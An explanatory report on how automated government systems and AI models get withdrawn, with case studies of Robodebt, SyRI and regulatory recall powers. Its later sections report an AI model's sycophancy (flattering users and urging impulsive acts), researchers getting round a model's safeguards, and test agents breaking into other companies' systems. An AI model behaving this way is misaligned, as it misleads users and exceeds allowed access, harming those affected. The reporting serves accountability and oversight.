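Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, looked for automated decision systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. They found 61 cases by asking experts in each country and searching news reports and official documents, mostly in 2020, and then studied 12 in depth. Thirty-one were systems stopped after going into use, nine after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 were bans or moratoriums that apparently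 came before any use, many of them on facial recognition. About half of the 61 cases concerned policing or the courts, and 12 concerned welfare benefits.

Most systems ended for several reasons at once. The commonest were:

| Reason | Systems, out of 61 |
|---|---:|
| Officials doubted that the system worked | 31 |
| Civil society groups criticised it or protested | 26 |
| Journalists investigated it critically | 24 |
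| Legal action, including new local bans | 19 |
| Officials worried about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| A government body reviewed it critically | 12 |
| Politicians intervened | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |

Outside pressure was more common when a system was already running. Journalists had criticised 17 of the 31 systems that ended after going into use, but only 7 of the other 30. Organisations may find it easier to drop a plan than a working system, though a working system harms more people, which gives journalists more to report.

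Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 campaigns against algorithms, including some that private companies ran. Only 24 of the 40 had ended. The researchers built a timeline of each campaign from public documents and found six phases, which could overlap, repeat or come in a different order:

1. **Discovery.** The public learns that the system exists or that it does harm. Pittsburgh tried out predictive policing for more than a year before residents heard of it.
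2. **Diagnosis.** Critics gather evidence. In Missouri, legal aid groups and home care nurses filled in assessments for 1,200 patients to estimate what a planned algorithm would do to their care.
3. **Dissemination.** The criticism reaches a wider audience. Oregon decided to drop a child welfare screening tool two weeks after the Associated Press reported on it.
4. **Dialogue.** The owner responds, sometimes by attacking the critics. An executive at an American eating disorder charity accused a woman of lying about its chatbot's harmful advice, and later retracted the accusation.
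5. **Decision.** The owner repairs the system, leaves it alone or gives it up, or a court or legislature ends it.
6. **Death.** The owner moves to another process, and the people harmed seek redress.

In most of the 24 cases, the owner chose to withdraw the system, as Amsterdam did with Smart Check. When a court or regulator forced the withdrawal, it took much longer, often several years. Consumer products were withdrawn faster than systems that governments used on people who did not know about them. Stand-alone products such as chatbots were also easier to withdraw than algorithms that other procedures depended on.

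A product may survive one customer's decision to stop using it. Johnson and colleagues report that PredPol, a predictive policing company, changed its name to Geolitica a month after the Los Angeles police stopped using its software. Another police technology company later acquired some of Geolitica's intellectual property.

Neither study shows how likely a campaign against a system is to succeed. Redden and colleagues included only systems that had been stopped or banned, so their figures don't show how often criticism works. Journalists had criticised 24 of those systems, which would be half of all the systems they criticised if the total were 48, but only one in a hundred if it were 2,400. Johnson and colleagues included 16 systems that survived, but they chose cases with plenty of public documents and counted a product as abandoned if even one customer dropped it. The 24 abandoned systems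 among their 40 cases therefore don't mean that campaigns succeed 60 per cent of the time.

Both studies also miss systems that ended quietly, for example because nobody renewed a contract. The reasons an organisation gives in public may not be the real ones. Johnson and colleagues suspect that pressure from shareholders and financial forecasts sometimes mattered too. The two collections are more useful for showing how systems end than for measuring how often they do.

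### Robodebt: five years from advice to end

Australia's Robodebt scheme tried to recover overpaid welfare benefits from people who had supposedly understated their earnings. Benefits depended on a person's earnings each fortnight, but the tax office held yearly totals. The scheme divided each total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher and the person could not explain the difference, the government demanded repayment.

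Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, then stops work to study and claims a benefit. She truthfully reports no income for the next 13 fortnights. Averaging spreads her income evenly across the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, so she seems to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. She has to find old payslips to prove she does not owe the debt. An expert who reported on averaging to the later public inquiry wrote on Austaxpolicy that the method was especially unsuitable for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

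The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it, according to federal judge Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*.

The warnings came before the scheme began. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, developed the idea in 2014. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes two of its managers who were uneasy that nobody had tested the proposal with policy or legal experts. LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* reports that in November 2014 lawyers advised the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, that averaging "did not accord with legislation". After that, at least six people or bodies could have stopped the scheme or helped to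 stop it.

Scott Morrison, the minister for social services, signed a document in February 2015 that said the plan would need a change in the law. Weeks later, the version for Cabinet said no legal change was needed. The public inquiry found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the warning had disappeared.

Cabinet could have refused the scheme, but the proposal did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. The package that included the scheme was projected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

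The Department of Human Services paused the scheme in January 2017, after people complained publicly about false debts. It fixed some problems with how people experienced the process, but kept the averaging and resumed the scheme.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined the scheme in early 2017 and concluded in April that it complied with the law. Officials had misled him about the 2014 advice. Even if he had criticised the scheme, he could only have made recommendations.

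The Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging when people challenged their debts. Each ruling settled only one person's case, so the department could cancel that debt and keep averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not usually publish these decisions, so claimants could not easily learn that others had already won.

Beach quotes the inquiry's finding that Alan Tudge, the minister for human services from 2016, used the media in a way that discouraged criticism. The inquiry thought the government should have abandoned or drastically changed the scheme at the start of 2017.

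People affected by the scheme challenged it in the Federal Court. In September 2019, while a test case brought by Deanna Amato was pending, the government's senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, advised that aspects of the averaging were unlawful. In November the government said it would stop relying on averaging alone, and the court declared, with the government's consent, that Amato's debt was invalid. This was five years after the first legal advice and about two months after the Solicitor-General's.

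The pause in 2017 shows that the department had the authority and the means to stop the scheme, and it could have gone back to checking payslips. But no forum both knew about the legal advice and could impose a decision. Robodebt therefore supports the claim that the power to revise a system is useful when people outside the department can see the evidence and force the department to respond to it. It does not support the stronger claim that an institution will correct its systems as long as the software and contracts allow it.

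The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme began in August 2022, after a change of government. Its 2023 report made 57 recommendations, including a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman, publication of important tribunal decisions, and a body with the power to audit automated decisions. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), the commissioner expressed dismay in the preface that the Ombudsman, the tribunal and two other oversight bodies had not hindered the scheme.

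Individual accountability took even longer. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people and found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by intentionally misleading the Department of Social Services in 2015 and the other by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison. It did not refer the two officials for prosecution, because a criminal court could not use key admissions they had made to the commission.

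### SyRI: a law that nobody could check

The Dutch government's System Risk Indication, or SyRI, linked records from municipalities, the tax authority, benefit agencies and other bodies to identify people who might be committing fraud. Cities could ask the social affairs ministry to run it on particular neighbourhoods. It produced reports on people who seemed to deserve investigation. The government did not automatically tell them and kept the risk model secret.

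Parliament passed the law behind SyRI in 2013 with little debate. In 2014, the data protection authority and the Council of State, which advises on legislation, criticised the detailed rules before they took effect. The Council said it was hard to think of any personal data that the rules would not allow SyRI to use. The ministry went ahead because it considered the safeguards sufficient. It also argued that publishing the model would help people evade it.

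Secrecy also made opposition difficult, because people who did not know that a system had flagged them could not appeal. So a coalition of civil rights groups sued in March 2018, and the trade union federation FNV later joined them. Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, supported the challenge. Rotterdam's mayor stopped a SyRI project in two neighbourhoods in July 2019 after residents protested.

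On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights and had no binding force. The court accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud, but said the law had to strike a fair balance between that aim and people's privacy. It could not find that the law did so, because SyRI was not transparent or verifiable enough. The government had not given the judges enough information to check how the model worked or whether it discriminated. The government did not appeal the ruling.

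SyRI ended about six years after the warnings, but the lawsuit took less than two years to reach judgment. The court could act faster than Australia's tribunal because it reviewed the law itself rather than one person's debt. Its ruling also had a broader effect, removing the legal basis for every SyRI project. However, such a lawsuit is possible only where organisations can sue on behalf of the public, which many countries restrict.

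A court ruling against one system does not prevent a government from building another. In 2024 the Dutch Senate approved a law on data sharing between public bodies that critics had nicknamed "Super SyRI". Supporters say it has better safeguards, and it is fair to judge it on those, but the ruling against SyRI did not settle how much data the state may combine.

### What makes systems hard to leave

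Robodebt and SyRI were government schemes, and the main obstacles to ending them were political. When a private company supplies the system, there are commercial obstacles too. In 2006, Indiana signed a ten-year contract with IBM and its partners, worth about $1.3 billion, to automate applications for food stamps, medical care and other benefits. Thousands of people wrongly lost benefits. Redden and colleagues describe how the contract bound the state even though the system did not work as promised. Indiana cancelled the contract in 2009, and the two sides then fought in court for about a decade.

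Trade secrecy makes it harder to prove that a system should be withdrawn. Los Angeles County tried out a commercial system that scored families for the risk of child abuse, and decided not to proceed because it couldn't see how each factor affected the scores. The county was still free to reject the system, but an agency that discovers the same problem five years into a contract will have much less choice, and may not be able to show the vendor that the scores are wrong.

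Withdrawing an automated system causes problems, even when a court has ordered it, if the staff who used to do the work have left or other systems depend on it. After courts ruled against algorithms that set the hours of home care for disabled people in some American states, officials had to rush to develop another process and train human assessors. In the invented city, if the housing department had started to use the fraud scores, switching off the model would disrupt tenancy inspections that the benefits office knew nothing about.

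Money already spent can also keep a system going. City officials who have spent €2 million on a model may feel that stopping would waste the money, although it is gone either way. Savings that a finance ministry has already budgeted for are harder to dismiss, because other departments may depend on them. To end Robodebt, the Australian government had to admit that savings of up to A$1.7 billion did not exist.

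Most of these problems have fairly ordinary remedies, provided that the city adopts them before it signs:

| Source of lock-in | Contract term | Fallback or internal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Long contract | Right to leave if errors pass an agreed limit, with the exit fee fixed in advance | A tested plan for working without the vendor |
| Trade secrecy | Access for auditors, courts and the city's own experts, under confidentiality if necessary | No purchase if the city can't test the model on its own claims |
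| Lost staff and skills | Vendor help during a handover | A few caseworkers who still process claims without scores |
| Linked databases | Return of all data in a common format | A list of every office that uses the scores |
| Sunk cost | Payment in stages, each after an evaluation | Review by someone who did not buy the system |
| Budgeted savings | No vendor fee based on the money recovered | Savings enter the budget only after a check of the results |

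Johnson and colleagues recommend that organisations limit what depends on an algorithm and set aside money for a back-up plan. Redden and colleagues want agencies to have staff who can question a vendor's claims. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that governments open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts, and that departments document the assumptions behind predicted savings so that the finance department can test them.

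European law now sets some of the contract terms. Under the Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, customers of cloud services can switch provider with at most two months' notice, usually followed by a transition of up to 30 days. From January 2027, providers may no longer charge for switching. Some of these rights are weaker for software that a vendor builds for one customer, such as a fraud model for a city. The right to move data also doesn't help an agency replace caseworkers who have left.

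These terms cost money, and a vendor may refuse them or raise its price. A small city has little bargaining power by itself. Several cities could jointly insist on the same exit terms but still choose different models, which would avoid some of the risks of a shared platform.

### Who can force a correction

If an organisation won't correct a system voluntarily, an authority can turn to two measures in the EU AI Act that everyday language often confuses. A withdrawal aims to prevent a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. A recall aims to get a system back from deployers, take it out of service or disable it. If an authority only withdrew the invented city's fraud model, the company could not sell it to other cities, but this city could go on using it to score claims unless the model was also recalled.

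Under Article 20, the provider of a faulty high-risk system must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it and tell the deployers. If the system threatens people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities. The provider is the first to judge its own product, which is the weakness of this rule.

Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, the national market surveillance authorities that enforce product rules evaluate an AI system when they have sufficient reason to consider it risky. If the system breaks the Act, the authority orders the company or deployer to fix, withdraw or recall it by a deadline of at most 15 working days. If they do not comply, the authority can ban, withdraw or recall the system in its own country. Other governments and the European Commission then have three months to object. Article 82 lets an authority demand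 action even against a system that follows the rules but is still dangerous.

On paper, this is much faster than the five years Robodebt took, but no order under Article 79 appears to have become public by late 2026. The Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, so it is too early to say whether authorities will have the staff and willingness to use these powers against other parts of their own governments.

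The GDPR lets data protection authorities ban the processing of personal data. In August 2020 the Austrian authority ordered the public employment service to stop using an algorithm that sorted jobseekers by their chances of finding work. A court overturned the order that December. In 2023 a higher court overturned that decision and sent the case back, so the order was still in dispute more than two years after it was issued.

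Courts have the best record so far. Redden and colleagues found ten legal challenges among their cases. Eight had succeeded, one was still undecided, and in the other the system ended before a judge could review it. Nearly all of these cases come from a collection of systems that ended, so the success rate for all lawsuits is surely lower. Winning is also expensive. Lawyers for people in Idaho who had lost home care spent about 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to secure a settlement. Few claimants can find lawyers willing to do that.

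In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can order a company to delete a model as well as the data behind it. This is meant to keep companies from benefiting from data they obtained or used unlawfully. For example, the photo app Everalbum trained facial recognition on users' pictures after misleading them about it, and in 2021 the FTC made the company delete the resulting models. Between 2019 and 2024, at least seven companies, including Cambridge Analytica, WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and Amazon's Ring, received deletion orders that covered algorithms or other products derived from such data.

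In December 2023 the FTC banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, after its system had wrongly identified customers as likely shoplifters. The order also required the company to delete the images and the algorithms it had developed from them. Rite Aid had already stopped using the technology in 2020, so the order's effect was to prevent the company from resuming its use.

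These orders come from settlements with companies and do not apply to a state benefits office. They also depend on who runs the FTC. In December 2025 the agency set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate fake reviews, citing the Trump administration's AI policy. That order had not required Rytr to delete a model, but the reversal makes it less certain that the FTC will often use model deletion, its strongest remedy.

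The duty to discontinue in M-25-21 does not depend on a regulator, but American federal agencies largely apply it to themselves. No power described here is quick, independent and well tested all at once. A city council that can vote to suspend its own system may therefore protect claimants better than any of these powers, as long as it has the figures.

### Finding and reopening past decisions

Withdrawing a system leaves its old decisions in force unless somebody reopens them. Johnson and colleagues found that in most cases where a system had been in use, the owner never reopened its decisions. As far as they could tell, employers did not reconsider applications the software had rejected, and Oregon did not reopen the child welfare reports its staff had closed.

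After students protested in 2020 against exam grades that an algorithm had adjusted, British exam boards replaced those grades with teachers' assessments. This was possible because every student was on a list and the teachers' assessments already existed. In Arkansas, the state paid $460,000 to three people whose home care an algorithm had cut, while hundreds of others affected by the same fault got nothing because they were not plaintiffs.

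Robodebt led to the largest repair effort, which took place in several stages. In 2020 the government cancelled the debts based on averaging and agreed to refund the A$751 million it had collected. A settlement approved by the Federal Court in June 2021 added A$112 million and included declarations that some decisions were invalid, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*.

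The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had never seen. They suggested that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was, which supported a more serious legal claim. In September 2024, two victims sought to appeal against the earlier settlement. A year later the government agreed to pay up to A$475 million more in compensation, plus legal and administrative costs, and Beach approved the deal in June 2026. Access to the records therefore more than quadrupled the compensation, years after the system had ended.

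Compensation depends on how officials calculated each debt. People from whom the government collected money for a debt based wholly on income averaging can receive a fixed A$1,750 without proving any further loss. People who never paid can receive A$1,000, but only if they show that the false debt harmed them. People can claim more by submitting evidence of their losses, including up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. Some relatives of people whose deaths the debts contributed to can also claim. People who received a letter and then supplied correct income figures get nothing, even if the experience frightened them. The administrators expect to finish the individual claims in July 2028, 13 years after the debt scheme began.

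One victim objected that people in severe financial hardship often could not afford a doctor, and so lack the medical records they now need. The judge still found the settlement fair overall, and some proof of loss is needed to direct a limited sum to those who suffered most. But as the objection shows, a faulty system can make it harder for people to collect evidence of what it did to them.

Requiring people to apply also leaves many out. About 125,000 people registered, according to *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (Garbutt-Young), but the government had asserted unlawful debts against about 433,000. Some of the others may have died or not wanted the money, but some probably never understood the notice. When an agency knows whom it wronged and by how much, it should pay them without waiting for a claim.

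Suppose the invented city learns in June that an update in March raised wrongful flags from 5 to 8 per cent. Over three months, that adds roughly 1,800 wrongful flags. To find these claimants, the city can run both versions on the same claims and compare the results, as it would when testing an update. That works only if it still has both versions and the data exactly as they were at the time. It also needs the caseworkers' notes to see which flagged claimants were paid on time and which waited for weeks. The people who gave up after being asked for more documents are the easiest to miss, because there is no refusal to reopen.

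This need for records conflicts with privacy law, which generally requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need. A city that kept every claim forever could also cause new harm if somebody stole the files. A reasonable limit would be to keep claims for the longest period in which a claimant can still appeal or sue, and to allow access only for those appeals and lawsuits. Orders to delete a model also conflict with the need for records, because the model may be the best evidence of whom it treated unfairly. A court or regulator could avoid this by keeping a sealed copy, which nobody may use to make decisions, until the last of the old cases has been reviewed.

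## Whether general-purpose AI models can be withdrawn

A court can order a city to stop using one fraud model, but a general-purpose model may run inside thousands of products at once, in countries with separate court systems. Suppose the invented city's website adds an assistant that answers claimants' questions about their payments. A local software firm built the assistant on a large company's model. If the assistant starts giving claimants the wrong appeal deadlines, who can stop it depends largely on where the model runs.

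### Three ways to supply a model

A company can run a model on its own computers and let people use it through a website or app, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Every message goes to OpenAI's service, so the company can end a model's use there by changing what the service runs. Users don't have to do anything for this change to take effect, and they can't prevent it.

Other firms build the model into their own products. The city's assistant might send each question to the model's maker through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. The maker can cut off access, but the software firm then has to find another model or close the assistant. Many firms also rent models through a cloud company such as Microsoft. The day after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, a worried customer asked on Microsoft's help site whether his own product was about to fail (Patel, 2026,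 *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well*). OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure service keep separate retirement calendars, according to Private DevOps. Ending a model's use in other firms' products can therefore require decisions by its maker, the cloud companies and each firm that built on it.

A company can also publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* calls a model open-weight if people are free to download, use and modify its weights. The city could keep a copy on its own server, and it would keep working even if the developer deleted the download page. The model's use would end only if everyone with a copy stopped running it, and nobody has a list of those people.

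So a single decision can end a model's use only where its maker runs it. Even then, the maker may withdraw the model from one service and keep it in another, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025, when the model had been in ChatGPT for almost a year. By Friday everyone had it. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people and, as OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people then used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

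OpenAI's staff watched how people used the update over the weekend, and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The update had lasted five days.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One rewarded the model during training for answers like those users had marked with a thumbs-up. People often like an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

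Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests, asked experienced staff to talk to the model, and tried it on a small number of users. The automated tests looked good and the users seemed to like the new version, but some of the staff said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and it decided to give the users' approval more weight than the staff's concerns. It later called this the wrong decision.

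A larger trial would probably not have helped, because it would only have measured more precisely whether people enjoy flattery, which was the wrong thing to measure. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when the figures look good, but it still decides for itself what counts as bad behaviour.

The rollback was easy because OpenAI had kept the old version and ran the service itself, and because few people could have come to depend on the new version in three days. But restoring the old model couldn't undo what users might have done on the new one's advice, such as quitting a job.

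### Users who wanted the model back

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT with "no deprecation period at all", as the software developer Simon Willison wrote (Willison (2025)). Users protested, and the next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that some paying subscribers could have it back. By 12 August, OpenAI had restored the model for all paying subscribers. Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a post in which he admitted that it had been a mistake to suddenly remove models that people depended on in their work.

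On 29 January, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT 15 days later, on 13 February. It said that some subscribers had needed more time to move creative work to another model and that others preferred GPT-4o's warmth. According to OpenAI, 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated could mean about 100,000 people. One of them wrote that any model can say "I love you" but that "Only GPT‑4o made me feel it". Business customers could keep GPT-4o until 3 April in the custom versions of ChatGPT they had built, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Custom versions that used retired models then moved automatically to newer ones.

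Whether this kind of reliance counts against withdrawal depends on what people would lose. A novelist who has organised her working day around the model loses time when it is withdrawn. She has a good claim to a few months' notice, but little reason to demand that OpenAI keep the old model running once she has found another way to work. Notice can't replace what someone loses if they talk to the model every night as a friend.

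Users' attachment to a model is also weak evidence that it is good for them, so the protests over GPT-4o don't show whether OpenAI should have kept it. A model that tells people what they want to hear will tend to have devoted users. Fortune reports that some GPT-4o users disliked its successor partly because OpenAI had added safeguards to discourage such attachment. People who missed GPT-4o were not necessarily harmed by it, and many may simply have liked how it wrote.

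Reliance is therefore a good reason to give people time and help, and sometimes to run the old model alongside the new one, as OpenAI did for six months. It is a much weaker reason to keep a model that is doing serious harm. Reliance also makes withdrawal harder, as Collingridge warned. OpenAI reversed a four-day-old update without apparent difficulty, but when it planned to remove a model that people had used for 15 months, it abandoned the plan within about a day.

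The users succeeded in August because OpenAI wanted to keep its subscribers. They had no forum that could require the company to explain itself, and nobody could enforce Altman's promise of "plenty of notice" when the company gave only 15 days. OpenAI could easily change its model, but the people affected had very little control over the changes.

### One model suspended and another shelved

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got round some of the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company couldn't reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. It also suspended Mythos 5, a version with fewer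 safeguards available only to selected partners. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day, but the company had to restore it separately on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services.

A public authority can stop a leading model within hours if the model runs on its maker's computers. The order against Fable 5 reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., and the company announced the suspension the same day. By comparison, Australia took five years to end Robodebt after the first legal warning.

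However, the order was a poor example of accountability. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, quotes Anthropic complaining that the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. Anthropic later said that weaker models could produce the same results as those in the Amazon report. Anthropic is not neutral, but outsiders cannot check which side was right if the government does not explain its order. An authority that needs to act this fast could still publish its reasons a few days later and let a court review them.

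The suspension would also have done more damage a year later. The model was only three days old, so few firms could have built much on it, and Anthropic's other models stayed available.

In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before releasing it. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised concerns, and that the company cited the need to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI gave up sales and lost time, but shelving a model is much easier than withdrawing one because no customer has to rewrite a product.

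Shelving a model also has a weakness, because the company can keep using it internally. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, an Anthropic spokesperson told the news site Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next one from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. He called the delay a precaution and said no particular security or safety risk had prompted it. No company appears to have withdrawn a leading model from public use over a safety fault between October and early December.

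### What stopping an agent leaves undone

Switching off a chatbot prevents further bad answers, but an agent may already have deleted files or sent data to a stranger, which switching it off cannot undo.

The company also has to know which agent to stop. In July 2026, agents from an OpenAI test got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, the intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI found only on 20 July, seven days after it ended, that its agents were probably responsible. Before then, even an instant off switch would have helped only if OpenAI's staff had some other reason to use it.

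The invented city's record-keeping agent takes 5,000 actions a day. If the city took a week to notice that the agent had gone wrong, staff would have 35,000 actions to examine. They could correct a wrong address, but they might never recover a payment to the wrong landlord, and they could not undo the disclosure of a claimant's medical history to an outsider. For such payments and disclosures, approval at a checkpoint matters more than the ability to stop the agent later.

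Finding the damage requires records of what each agent did. KTVU reported that Anthropic's staff reviewed 141,000 test runs before the company announced in July that its systems had broken into three organisations. Google didn't disclose until September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked, that its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems in May. A company that finds such a problem should have to tell the people affected straight away, because they may be able to limit the damage even if the company can't.

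### The European Commission's power to recall a model

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power, set out on its *Article 93* page, to ask a provider of a general-purpose AI model to comply with its duties under the AI Act, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission's AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first. Under Article 101, a provider that ignores a request can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

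The Commission can ask for measures to reduce a risk only after it has evaluated the model and found serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU. Article 93 does not set this condition for a recall, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate". That would allow a fast response in an emergency, though a provider could presumably still argue in court that a recall went too far.

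The Commission has so far used a much weaker power, sending its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes two sets of questions. One concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

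On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission had not publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents before. It does not appear to have requested one by early December, though four months is a short time to judge a new power. Staffing could be a problem. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect.

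A provider that runs its own model could comply with a recall by cutting off users in the EU. A provider that has published the weights could only take down its own download page, and copies on other people's computers would keep working. The authorities would then have to pursue the people who run the copies, probably one at a time.

The EU's ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December, shows how regulators might reduce the supply of apps they can't recall. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta on the first day what they were doing to stop such apps from spreading through their services. Pressure on app stores and search engines could make a banned app hard to find, but it won't remove the app from phones that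 already have it.

### The case for weights that nobody can take back

Published weights are hard to recall, which also protects people who use them responsibly. If the city had downloaded its assistant's model, it would not have to switch when the provider retired that model, and no foreign government could turn the assistant off. Claimants' questions could stay on the city's own server. The city could also keep the exact version that answered each question, which it would need if claimants appealed over a wrong answer.

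Researchers also benefit, because with the weights they can examine a model without its maker's permission and repeat an experiment on the same version years later. The Chinese company DeepSeek, which became popular by publishing its models, values open weights for research, competition and independent safety checks, according to Inc. Russia. One discussion on OpenAI's developer forum includes a request for the company to publish the weights of its video model Sora 2 before shutting it down.

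The opposing argument concerns faults that the developer discovers too late. Commenting on GPT-4o, Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute said of open-source models that "you can't roll these things back". A developer could publish a repaired version, but every user would have to install it. Many might not, just as many hospitals kept Epic's old sepsis model. A fault can also pass into products that other firms build on the model. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), the Chinese government's AI safety framework describes this danger.

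Deliberate misuse is the more serious worry. A company that runs its own model can watch for dangerous requests and improve its filters. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that these filters don't necessarily come with a downloaded copy.

Publishing a model's weights takes the power to revise it away from its maker and gives it to everyone who has a copy. This is mostly an improvement for a city that wants to correct its mistakes. A department can stop or replace its assistant on any day, and it can't tell the council that a distant company changed the model without warning. But this arrangement gives no protection against someone who uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, because only the attacker can stop that copy. Open weights can therefore strengthen accountability for ordinary errors, such as a wrong deadline, but nearly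 all the protection against a capability that could help someone kill many people has to come before publication.

### Staged release and notice periods

DeepSeek published a policy on 3 December 2026 that tries to make this distinction. It names four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. The policy then compares each new model with its competitors in each area, as Inc. Russia describes:

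- **Level 1:** a model weaker than the best open models. DeepSeek can publish its weights after standard checks.
- **Level 2:** a model that matches or beats the best open models but not the best closed ones. It needs a further risk assessment and approval from an internal ethics committee, and DeepSeek may publish it in stages.
- **Level 3:** a model that matches or beats the best closed models in at least one dangerous area. DeepSeek must show a sufficient margin of safety, and otherwise may delay the release, limit the model's abilities or publish a different version.

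Approval to offer a model online doesn't include approval to publish its weights. DeepSeek also plans to test models with the online service's protections switched off, which better reflects what an attacker could do with a copy of the weights.

The comparison with competitors makes some sense, because publishing a model adds little danger if anyone can already download a better one. But the standard falls whenever another company publishes a more powerful model. A model that would be at level 3 this year could be at level 1 in two years without becoming any safer. DeepSeek also assesses its own models under the policy. The Chinese government could stop a release, as Tech Policy Press points out, but it allowed several recent ones.

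A company can also release a model to a small group first. Google did this in September with Gemini 4 Argon, which it withheld from the general public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This method works well for common faults if somebody is looking for them, but badly for rare ones. A fault that seriously harms one user in 100,000 each week would harm 5,000 people a week among 500 million weekly users. A trial with 10,000 users would produce one case every ten weeks on average, and would have to run for about 30 weeks to have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one.

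A developer planning to release open weights could sensibly offer the model online for some months first, while it can still be withdrawn, and publish the weights only if no serious fault appears. The online period wouldn't reveal what people could do after removing the model's protections, so the developer would also have to run tests like DeepSeek's.

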